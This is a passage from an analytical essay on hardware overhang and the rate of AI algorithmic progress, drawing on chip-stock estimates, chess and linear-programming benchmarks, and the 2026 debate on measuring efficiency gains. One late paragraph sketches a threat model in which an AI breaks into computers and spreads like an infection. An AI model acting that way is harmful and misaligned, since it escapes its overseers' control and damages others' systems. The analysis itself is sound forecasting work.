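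The other objection concerns FLOP as a unit. A commenter under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* points out that a GPU reaches its rated speed only when it multiplies large, dense blocks of numbers. The brain's signals are sparse because most synapses are inactive at any moment. A GPU that simulated them would spend its time fetching scattered values from memory. The RTX 4090 can fetch about 10^12 bytes a second. If each of 10^14 signals per second required one new byte, the card would run a hundred times too slowly.

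A penalty of that size would raise the lifetime total from the equivalent of 10^24 FLOP to 10^26, eliminating the margin between the brain and a large training run. But it applies most clearly to a program that imitates the brain synapse by synapse. Carlsmith estimates how many FLOP a computer would need to produce the same behaviour as the brain, without assuming that the brain itself performs anything like FLOP. He does assume that the computer has enough memory and fast enough connections to keep its processors busy, and he warns against concluding from his figures that any particular computer could match a person.

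### The world's stock of chips

Enough hardware exists even with the hundredfold penalty. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 chip companies had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, of which about 16 million were running. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's sales in the last quarter of that year at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5 percent of the total, so all the companies together sold about 4.5 million. If quarterly sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate in Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, companies sold about 13 million more in the first half of 2026, bringing the total to around 33 million.

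This figure is rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases its estimates on company revenue, analysts' reports and news coverage, and most of its uncertainty ranges span a factor of about two. H100-equivalents also measure only theoretical peak speed. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, August 2026) gave a lower figure of about 20 million chips in data centres.

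Whether the total is 20 or 33 million makes no difference to the answer. At Carlsmith's central figure, running a lifetime of computation in 100 days takes 460 H100s, about one in 70,000 of the larger total. At the top of his range it takes 46,000 H100s, or one in 700, and the largest data centres each have several times that many. Only the extreme case of 10^21 FLOP per second needs more than the existing hardware. It would take 460 million H100s, more than twice the 200 million chips that Satariano and colleagues say the world is on pace to have by the end of 2028.

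Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI chips, so these totals exclude gaming cards, which should be included if Byrnes is right. Nvidia had sold about 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023, when he wrote, apparently most of them to individuals.

### New programs on old machines

The brain shows that an efficient algorithm exists, though that algorithm is a product of evolution rather than programming. In a few fields, however, programmers have found algorithms that let old computers do tasks that had seemed to need much better ones.

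In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, using 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) tested how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with a modern program. Hippke had the program Stockfish 8 play 10,000 games against slowed-down versions of itself and against older programs. He slowed it by limiting the number of positions it could examine, then used published benchmarks to work out when ordinary processors had become fast enough to examine that many. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating, 2850 on the Elo scale of chess strength, at the speed of a 486 desktop computer from 1994.

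Hippke corrected this result a year later in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. He had first compared computers by general processor speed, but this time he used measurements of how many positions Stockfish examines per second on old chips. When he cut the search from 17.5 million positions per move to 68,000, a factor of 256, the program's rating fell from 3302 to 2802, just below Kasparov's. By this estimate, a home computer from 1997 could have run Stockfish at that level. Contemporary chess programs did not reach it on a home computer until about 2006, so better algorithms were worth roughly ten years of hardware progress.

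The old computers would have needed extra memory. Hippke gave Stockfish a gigabyte, which he concedes in a comment on the first test was almost unheard of on a 486. The advantage of a better program also shrank on very slow machines. Halving the compute lowered Stockfish's rating by 14 points at full speed, but by more than 300 at the bottom of the range.

Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network program, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000. Stockfish 8 relies on search rules that people wrote by hand. Hippke notes that some old machines could not have run the larger neural networks. The neural-network result is more relevant to today's AI, and it gives less reason to expect that old hardware would be enough. The test also covers only playing chess, not developing the program. Leela's developers trained it on modern machines, and Stockfish's developers play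 thousands of quick games to check each change to the code. Someone with a 1997 computer could have run the finished program but would have had great trouble developing it.

The gain was larger in production planning. In *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology cited a benchmark from the German mathematician Martin Grötschel, which used linear programming to find the best production plan. Linear programming is a method for problems in which all the costs and limits are simple sums. Solving the benchmark would have taken 82 years with the computers and algorithms of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute, which is roughly 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

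Dividing the 82 years by each factor separately shows how much the algorithms alone contributed. The 1988 algorithms would have needed a month on a 2003 computer, while the 2003 algorithms would have needed about 17 hours on a 1988 computer. A company in 1988 therefore already had enough hardware to solve the problem in less than a day, and lacked only the algorithms, which took another fifteen years to develop.

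Chess and linear programming are narrow problems, which may allow larger gains than general ones. They have fixed rules and an exact measure of success, so a programmer can prove or test that a shortcut is safe and skip most of the work. An AI that has to write software, run a laboratory and negotiate a contract has no single structure like that to exploit. Some tasks also require a minimum amount of computation, whatever the algorithm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, once suggested that a superintelligence could fit human-level intelligence onto a 286, a chip from 1982. A critic answered that just processing every pixel of a live video would take more operations than the chip can perform.

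A neural network with fewer than 50 million parameters can beat any person at chess, a game people once thought used the full power of the human mind. A honey bee, by comparison, has perhaps a billion synapses. Citing chess, the researcher Paul Christiano said in 2018 that a brain no more capable than a crow's might conceivably outperform human scientists if it were designed specifically for science. Nobody has built such a system, and the brain remains the only known case of general intelligence that runs on little energy.

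### Whether anyone will find the algorithm soon

The brain is weak evidence that researchers will find an equally efficient algorithm soon. Neuroscientists have studied it for more than a century and still disagree about what the layers of the cortex do. Byrnes himself says that people have failed to find the brain's algorithm despite decades of work and billions of dollars, and he guesses that AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away. Several commenters under his essay think even this is too confident. One argues that if language models are a dead end, there is no strong reason to expect a much better method within ten years.

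Byrnes replies that simple ideas can go undiscovered for a long time. One of his examples is wheels on suitcases, which somebody could have invented many years earlier. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem still unsolved when he wrote despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that a long search for a proof does not mean the proof has to be complicated.

Cheaper compute may make the search easier. The commenter who priced a human lifetime at $200,000 argues that researchers have only recently been able to afford many brain-scale experiments, so earlier failures are weak evidence about the next decade. But on these grounds alone, he would put the chance of AGI within ten years no higher than about 25 percent.

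A new paradigm may also be closer to today's methods than the term suggests. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes AI methods as a family tree, in which neural networks date from the 1950s, modern deep learning from about 2010 and the transformer from 2017. The brain is itself a neural network, so an AGI would very likely have at least that much in common with today's models. If it also used deep learning, researchers would need only a new form of a method they already know well, and they could test it on existing chips.

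## How algorithmic progress is measured

Algorithmic efficiency, A, is the ratio of the compute an older method needs to the compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance. Researchers convert this gain to an average yearly growth rate over the time between the two methods, so a tenfold gain in three years is about 2.2 times a year.

The two amounts are hard to measure. Researchers can retrain old and new systems side by side, but this is so expensive that most such experiments use tiny models. They can instead collect data on existing models and use statistics to separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 1.3 to 60 times a year, and much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers count.

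### The first measurements

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI retrained AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in deep learning, and a series of later networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They measured how much compute each needed to reach AlexNet's original accuracy, with the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1 percent of images. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

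The measured gain depends on the target score and the task. AlexNet reached 78.8 percent accuracy after 62 passes through the data, and another 28 passes added 0.3 points. If training had stopped after 62, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. In translation, the 2017 transformer used 61 times less compute to match a 2014 system.

The method also can't measure new capabilities, because there is no older run to compare them with. Hernandez and Brown guess that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, to match the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken a thousand times more compute, so they think 44 is probably too low. Any estimate of a training overhang has the same problem, since an algorithm for transformative AI would do things that no existing system can.

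*Algorithmic progress in language models* used statistics on 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It started from the Chinchilla law, in which loss depends on the number of parameters N and training tokens D, and let each parameter and token count for more as the years pass:

L = L∞ + a ÷ (N × g^t)^α + b ÷ (D × h^t)^β

Here t is the number of years since a base year, and g and h are the yearly improvements in how well methods use parameters and data. Since training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, compute efficiency improves by g × h a year. In the preferred fit, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, a factor of 2.7 a year. The 95 percent confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a factor of roughly 6 to 2 a year. Bengio and colleagues still use this range as their estimate of algorithmic progress.

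The trend, extended from 2014 to 2023, implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold, but no comparison in the dataset shows even a 10,000-fold gain. Newer models also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effects of better methods from those of more compute. And the equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, one of the paper's lead authors, calls that assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's February 2026 post *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and cites Parker Whitfill's argument that true growth could be up to nine times slower than the paper estimates.

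### Estimates from recent models

Loss on old text collections says little about today's models, and most newer tests last only a year or two before models score close to the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Their model assumes that a score depends on the gap between a system's capability and a benchmark's difficulty, so two systems can be compared through a chain of overlapping tests even if they never took the same one. They then related capability to training compute C:

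capability = k × ln(C) + b

The constant k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb ÷ k).

Estimating k requires families of models that differ in size but share a training recipe. Three families had enough data, all from Meta's LLaMA series and with four models each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, which gives a gain of about 6 times a year. But the estimate depends heavily on which family is used. LLaMA and LLaMA 2 give gains of 5 and 4 times a year, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 20, and the difference is unexplained. The full range is 1 to 50 times a year. The central estimate rises to 9 among models with the best methods for their time, whether or not they were the most capable.

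*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimates a faster rate. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. Over 2023 to 2025, the median line shows the required compute falling 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gives 60-fold. The post's overall guess for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

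Fitting lines through so few points can produce absurd results. Ho's example is GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. That would imply a fivefold efficiency gain per month, or 240-million-fold a year. A more likely explanation is that xAI used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI did. These lines also measure only "catch-up", which is how quickly the training compute needed for a capability falls after somebody has demonstrated it, and not how quickly better methods extend the most advanced systems.

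Ho's own best guess, counting all stages of training, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses lower figures, pooling the 8.4-month estimate for language models with a 9-month halving time for image recognition and a figure based on the price of running models. For a fixed score on a set of hard science questions, that price has fallen by a factor of 3.2 a year, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. The three figures are close, but that may be partly chance, since different advances can lower the cost of running a model and the cost of training it.

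### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Most of these estimates give a total without showing how much each innovation contributed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* credits the transformer with a factor of about 7, but its method cannot give reliable figures for most single innovations. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to measure the contributions by experiment. They began with ablations, which change one component of a system at a time to see how much it contributes. They took a small modern transformer and swapped in older versions of parts such as the optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters) and the way the network encodes word order. Most changes made a difference of less than a factor of 2.

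Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from replacing the older LSTM network with the transformer, gives 21.7. When the researchers tested all the improvements together, the gain was only 7.9, because the effects of some improvements overlap. They then multiplied this by estimates from other papers: 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each token, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The result is about 76, a factor of 290 below the 22,000 implied by the earlier trend.

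They looked for the missing gains in larger runs. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, while a transformer relates all the tokens to one another directly. They trained both at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters for the transformers, and fitted a power law to the loss above an assumed floor of 1.9. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A transformer with four of the post-2017 improvements removed had an exponent of 0.089, so most of the difference came from the transformer architecture itself.

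Because the slopes differ, the transformer's advantage depends on the target loss. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. To match an LSTM trained with C FLOP, a transformer needs compute proportional to C^(0.067 ÷ 0.093), or C^0.72. The factor saved is therefore proportional to C^0.28, which nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in C.

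The other gain that grew with scale came from correcting Kaplan and colleagues' advice to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. The 2022 Chinchilla study found that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. Following the earlier advice wasted little compute in small runs and more in large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the typical training budget of a notable model in 2023. GPT-4 used roughly a thousand times more. At the smaller budget, the move from LSTMs to transformers gives a gain of 352 times, the Chinchilla correction 3.7 times and everything else 2.6 times, for a total of about 3,360 times. Since the gains multiply, their logarithms add, and each innovation's share is the logarithm of its gain divided by the logarithm of the total. The transformer's share is ln(352) ÷ ln(3,360), or 72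 percent, and the Chinchilla correction's is 16 percent.

The shares are less uncertain than the total. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total would range from 485 to almost 36,000, but the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it. Ho objected that the LSTM runs in an earlier version of the paper used less than 10^17 FLOP, which meant extrapolating the curve by five orders of magnitude or more. The paper also concedes that LSTMs might scale better with more careful tuning, which few people have tried because the field moved to transformers.

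### One innovation that looks like years of progress

An innovation is scale-dependent if its benefit changes with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues replace the single multiplier A with a function f(C), so that the new method needs C ÷ f(C) FLOP to match the old method with C FLOP. Davidson's hypothetical network design illustrates how scale dependence affects a yearly rate of progress. The design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25 FLOP. If the benefit follows a power law between those points, it grows by a factor of 1.29 with every tenfold increase in compute.

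| Compute with the old design (FLOP) | Gain | Compute with the new design (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.1 | 9.1 × 10^19 |
| 10^21 | 1.4 | 7.0 × 10^20 |
| 10^23 | 2.4 | 4.2 × 10^22 |
| 10^25 | 4.0 | 2.5 × 10^24 |

Suppose somebody invents this design when typical runs use 10^20 FLOP, and no other algorithmic advance follows. If budgets grow fivefold a year, they reach 10^25 FLOP after about seven years. An analyst who compares the two designs at each year's typical budget will see the gain rise from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 4, and will report that algorithms are improving by 20 percent a year. A university group that still trains at 10^20 FLOP will have had a single 10 percent gain over the whole period.

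The choice of baseline can affect measured algorithmic progress as much as scale does. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. The models' efficiency improves by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays constant at a factor of 2 relative to ordinary transformers.

Real data show a similar spread. The same group estimates that the gains from 2012 to 2023 were about 20-fold for models trained with 10^16 FLOP, 155-fold at 10^18 and 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10^22, or 1.3, 1.6 and 2.1 times a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) traces the problem to the standard procedure, which attributes to algorithms any improvement that compute does not explain, much as economists estimate productivity. The procedure assumes that better algorithms multiply the value of compute equally at every scale. In the paper's extreme counterexample,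 better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them, and capabilities stagnate if compute stops growing.

Some innovations become less useful at scale. Muon, a recent optimizer, saves compute in moderate runs, but *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts that its advantage will shrink in larger ones, possibly to nothing. Steeper slopes may also be more common than the LSTM experiments suggest. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that some changes, such as enlarging a network during training, give savings that increase with scale. Whether existing hardware could be enough therefore depends on the multiplier at the scale of the largest run, which small experiments may predict badly.

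### Whether better data counts

*Algorithmic progress in language models* could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data, since both lower the compute needed for a given loss. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data accounts for most of the progress. Developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered and often machine-written text aimed at the skills they want, and two of the companies that label data for them each had revenue of around a billion dollars. He suspects that Llama 2 still beats the much newer Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008. Nobody tests for such recall, so the newer model looks more efficient at everything.

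For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained the recipes on the different collections with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. That is about a third of the product of the two separate factors, so here too the gains overlap.

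This is good evidence for small models, but the balance could differ for large ones. Small models benefit from careful data selection because their capacity is limited, whereas large models can learn even from mediocre text. The experiment also doesn't measure the value of innovations that mainly keep very large training runs stable. Most of the newer datasets are subsets of the same web crawl, and the gains from selecting within a fixed stock of text will eventually run out.

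Gundlach disagrees about the cause. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, he analyses a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. With data and model size fixed, efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Adding rough estimates of the gains from data raises this to 2.2, but he attributes much of the difference to how developers used their data. OpenAI ran GPT-2 through the same text many times, while later developers used fresh text and chose better proportions of data to parameters. He estimates that higher-quality text alone improved efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 over the whole period. He finds the case for data stronger on specialised tests, such as advanced mathematics.

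Distillation, which trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", raises a different accounting problem. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 3 percent of the compute. That is a more than thirtyfold efficiency gain if one counts only the student, but training both models took 3 percent more compute than training BERT alone. Distillation reduces the compute needed to copy an existing capability, but not the compute needed to reach a new one. It can therefore explain why other developers catch up quickly, but it does not bring the first transformative system closer.

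### Whether post-training counts

Pretraining loss doesn't measure the gains from post-training, which are large. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a finding that, on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer. Ho estimates that the gain is equivalent to using roughly ten times the training compute. But a reasoning model uses more compute on every answer, which offsets part of the compute saved in training.

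Nobody has a reliable trend for post-training, because companies publish little about how much compute it takes. Benchmark studies capture some of its effect on scores but often don't count all the compute it uses. Developers also tune models for the benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is on other tasks. Ho thinks this tuning exaggerates progress modestly, since models also improve at tasks outside the benchmarks.

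### The dispute of 2026

In February 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) questioned whether the fast rates describe algorithms at all. Byrnes argues that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, add up to less than a factor of 10, or about 30 percent a year. He relies largely on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, and concludes that the 8-month halving time is mostly an artifact, because the method counts gains from scaling up the transformer, which dates from 2017, as continuing algorithmic progress.

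Byrnes also doubts Dario Amodei's guess that algorithms improve about fourfold a year, because he suspects it involves double counting. For example, a company's chips might run at 60 percent of their peak speed, then fall to 40 percent when the company moves to a larger cluster. If engineers restore the original 60 percent, they may record a 1.5-fold gain, even though each chip is only as efficient as before the move. Anyone who multiplies that gain by the growth in chips counts the same improvement twice. This argument is speculative, since Byrnes admits he has never trained a large language model, while Amodei has seen many training runs firsthand.

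As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a 2026 program that trains a model matching GPT-2 for $73. Training the original cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the price has fallen by a factor of about 600 in seven years. Byrnes roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to code that uses the chips better, and 8 to data. On this split, learning algorithms alone improved by about 26 percent a year, or 69 percent with data included. The split is a guess, but it shows that people who agree on the facts can still get very different rates of algorithmic progress, depending on whether they count data.

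A commenter on the post objected that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six innovations, while the field has produced more than forty, many of them used in recent Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Gundlach replied that his paper covers innovations only up to 2023 and that several later ones are important. The same commenter pointed to DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher, which matched two 2023 models on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute, though its paper described no algorithm that would explain the result. Byrnes answered that Gopher had trained on about twenty times as much text from books. Both explanations are consistent with the result, so it does little to resolve the disagreement.

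Byrnes attributes the falling price of running models mainly to distillation. One critic argued that distillation should give a single large saving when people first adopt it and none afterwards. Byrnes replied that the teacher models keep improving, so a student model of fixed size improves too. The critic largely accepted this, except where the student learns from written-out reasoning, which arguably counts as a better algorithm.

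Ho's post appeared two weeks later and accepts much of the argument. He finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone improved tenfold a year, because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, would then differ a millionfold in efficiency despite fairly similar designs. He thinks better data and scale-dependent innovations each explain part of the gains, but he isn't sure that even together they explain all of them. Capabilities kept rising in 2025 although training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale dependence. He still keeps his estimate of tenfold a year, because it measures the total effect of better algorithms, data and post-training. Byrnes's 30 percent covers a small part of that total, so both figures can be right.

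| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core learning algorithm since 2018, without the transformer or Chinchilla | 1.3 |
| Patel and Han | Model recipes and public data, runs up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.6 |
| Gundlach | Small model with fixed data and size | 1.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023, extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.1 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023, including data | 2.7 |
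| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores of the most capable models, without distilled models | 6 |
| Epoch AI | Ho's guess for all stages of training | 10 |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing capabilities, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |

For a training overhang, the relevant rate is that of progress at the largest scale, toward capabilities no model has yet reached. It should include gains from data and post-training, which help a developer get more out of the same chips, but not gains from distilling an existing model. The closest match in the table is the estimate of 6, despite its range of 1 to 50. At that rate, the hundredfold gain in the earlier example would take about two and a half years instead of a little over four, so ordinary progress could make existing hardware sufficient sooner. A jump equal to four years of progress would also have to be about 1,300-fold, compared with about eightyfold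 at a rate of 3.

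## Whether algorithmic progress comes in jumps

An average gain of sixfold a year could come from steady small improvements, or from one large idea every few years with little in between. Companies and governments can follow steady improvements and adjust to them. The argument about breakthroughs holds only if there is a real chance that a single idea will deliver several years of progress at once.

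### Efficiency, capability and effect

Writers use "jump" for a sudden change in efficiency (how much compute a given result takes), in capability (what models can do) or in AI's effect on the world. Any one of these can change suddenly while the others change very little.

The transformer was a jump in efficiency. In 2017 it needed 61 times less compute to match a translation system from 2014. OpenAI measured efficiency gains of 1.7-fold a year in image recognition, and at that rate a 61-fold gain would take almost eight years. But the transformer still only translated sentences, somewhat better than earlier networks did, and few people outside the field noticed it.

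OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, was a jump in capability over GPT-2, although their designs were nearly the same. It could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which OpenAI describes as the next major leap after GPT-2's ability to write coherent paragraphs. The jump came mainly from a much larger training run.

A company can also have a new capability for more than a year before the public sees it. One example is reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) dates OpenAI's first convincing results with them to mid-2023. The public first saw one, o1, in September 2024.

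ChatGPT had a sudden effect on the world without a comparable jump in ability. Developers had been using similar OpenAI models for months before its release in November 2022. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) compares the AI boom to the web, which spread quickly in the 1990s because homes and offices already had computers, modems and telephone lines. Similarly, factories were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year before ChatGPT, mostly for video games, and could quickly switch to AI chips.

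Strictly, the premise requires a jump in efficiency at the scale of the largest training runs, because such a jump would let existing chips train a far more capable system. A government that has to respond will care more about what AI systems can do and what effects they have, both of which can change suddenly while efficiency improves smoothly.

### The case for a missing insight

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expect the rise of AI to be sudden. In Astral Codex Ten's summary of their view, somebody might develop a new paradigm that works much better than deep learning, which would make forecasts based on compute irrelevant. Such a paradigm could arrive at any level of compute, and a sufficiently clever person might be able to think of it today.

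The best-known evidence people cite for jumps is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. For millions of years, apes and early humans had little technology beyond simple tools. Modern humans, whose brains are about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, went on to build nuclear weapons and travel to the moon. If a fairly small change in the brain made that difference, a fairly small change in an algorithm might do the same for AI.

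Byrnes believes that the cortex runs one fairly simple learning algorithm. A program with most of that algorithm might do nothing impressive until the missing parts were added, and then it could learn almost anything. He guesses that it would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive version to an AI far better than people at nearly everything.

The history of language models gives this view some support. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two changes, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, account for 88 percent of the efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023. But much of the transformer's gain came only as compute budgets rose. On their fitted curve, the gain is 352-fold at the typical budget of 2023 and about 50-fold at a budget a thousand times smaller. A 50-fold gain still equals about four years of progress at the rate of 2.7-fold a year, so the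 transformer would count as a jump if it had replaced the older LSTM design in a single step.

### Why a cruder version usually comes first

The move from the LSTM to the transformer took more than one step. In 2014 researchers added attention, a mechanism that relates words to one another directly, to recurrent networks such as the LSTM. The transformer later kept attention and dropped recurrence. Each step was smaller than a comparison between a plain LSTM and a modern transformer suggests.

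Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that technology usually develops incrementally. A slightly worse version of an invention is easier to make than the full version and nearly as valuable, so if many people are working on the problem, somebody will build the worse version first. For AI, this means that systems that transform the economy should appear before systems able to transform it much more quickly. Christiano called this a "slow takeoff", although he did not expect it to be slow in the ordinary sense. His test was that the world economy would double within four years before it first doubled within one.

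The argument holds only if enough people are working on the approach and a partial version is useful. Byrnes's scenario meets neither condition, since few researchers work on brain-like algorithms and he thinks an incomplete one might achieve very little. The argument is much stronger for improvements to language models, where thousands of researchers look for small gains and companies can sell each one.

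Christiano also disputes the lesson from chimpanzees. According to Astral Codex Ten, he points out that evolution never selected chimpanzees for engineering. Their ancestors could have had most of what engineering takes without using it, so a small change could release a lot of ability at once. But AI companies work directly on the abilities they want and would use them much earlier.

Davidson answers with a thought experiment that favors jumps. In it, evolution has been selecting for speed. It produces cheetahs and falcons, and then by accident it produces humans, who run slowly but build cars and rockets. The jump therefore occurs in the trait being selected for. Davidson thinks such evidence would be two to three times as likely in a world where a new technique could improve AI by orders of magnitude within a few months as in a world where it couldn't. Someone who started with a 5 percent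 probability that such a technique is possible would then raise it to between 10 and 14 percent. Davidson thinks the actual update should be smaller, because the scenario is imaginary and would be only one example.

### Jumps in other technologies

Older technologies offer more examples. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, measured how many years ahead of the previous trend each advance came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 equals 100 years of progress at that rate. Since only five years have passed, it came 95 years early.

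The researchers counted an advance as a discontinuity if it came more than 10 years ahead of the previous trend, and as a large one if it came more than 100 years ahead. They called a discontinuity robust if the trend was clear enough that the new record fell well outside any plausible continuation. They examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology and found 88 discontinuities in 20 of the trends. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events and appeared in 12 of the trends.

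| Advance | Measure | Years of progress at the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |
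| AlexNet, 2012 | Errors in image recognition | less than 10 |
| Chess programs, 1984–2018 | Rating of the best program | less than 10 at every step |

Jumps are probably less common than these counts suggest, because the researchers chose trends they thought were likely to contain one. Large discontinuities appeared in 11 of the 16 trends that track a single feature of a product, such as the height of a building, but in none of the six that track how well a product does its main job. A score across many AI benchmarks is more like those six, though six trends are too few to prove much.

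Nuclear weapons are the standard exception to Christiano's rule, because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical explosives and a nuclear bomb needs a minimum amount of material to work. A commenter in *observed patterns around major technological advancements* thinks physics explains less of the suddenness than people assume. On this view, some of it came from a long build-up, since making enough uranium and plutonium was a large part of the work. Another commenter rejects this as an attempt to explain away a real break in history. If the build-up did matter, AI may advance more suddenly than the bomb did, since the chips already exist.

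The AlexNet result is weak evidence against jumps because only two years of earlier competition scores were available for comparison. A critic in a later forum discussion called such reasoning numerology. He thought 2012 mattered because researchers had found a method with much room to improve, which one year's error rate could not show.

Some advances changed the rate of later progress more than they changed the level at the time. After 1987, the highest superconducting temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. After the printing press, the number of books doubled every 43 years instead of every 104. A forecaster who looked only for a sudden jump in level would underestimate such advances.

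The ten-year threshold is also very high for a field that moves as fast as AI. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, an algorithm that arrived ten years early would have to be 60 million times more efficient. A jump of four years, or about 1,300-fold, would not count as a moderate discontinuity, yet it could make existing chips sufficient for systems that regulators expected to be years away. The study is good evidence that century-sized jumps are rare, but much weaker evidence about jumps of three to five years.

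### Whether spare hardware creates a threshold

In a 2019 forum exchange, one participant argued that spare hardware cannot cause a jump by itself. They reasoned that if an AI reached a high level of ability by using a hardware overhang, a slightly earlier AI with somewhat worse algorithms or data could have used the same hardware to reach a somewhat lower level.

The arithmetic of effective compute, A × C, supports this. A 10 percent rise in A raises the product by only 10 percent, however large C is. But the argument depends on developers using all their chips at every step. A company that considers an approach a dead end will not spend a billion dollars on it, so the first large run may come long after the method has started to improve. The company would then put all its spare hardware to use at once, and capability could jump even though the algorithm had improved gradually.

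Another participant replied that a slightly earlier AI built before the key insight cannot make good use of the hardware, while one built after it already has the full advantage. This is correct for an insight that cannot be divided into parts, but the two sides disagree about whether such insights exist, and the size of the overhang does not affect the answer. The insights behind the transformer and o1 both had useful partial versions. Attention worked in recurrent networks before the transformer, and people got better answers by asking ordinary models to reason step by step before anyone trained a model like o1.

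The exchange also covered a threshold that does not depend on any insight. An AI that can break into computers could use them to break into more. The attack dies out if each captured machine leads to fewer than one further capture on average, but if the average is even slightly above one, it spreads like an infectious disease until something stops it. A small gain in skill could therefore have a sudden effect on the world, but this gives no reason to expect a jump in efficiency.

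### Reasoning models

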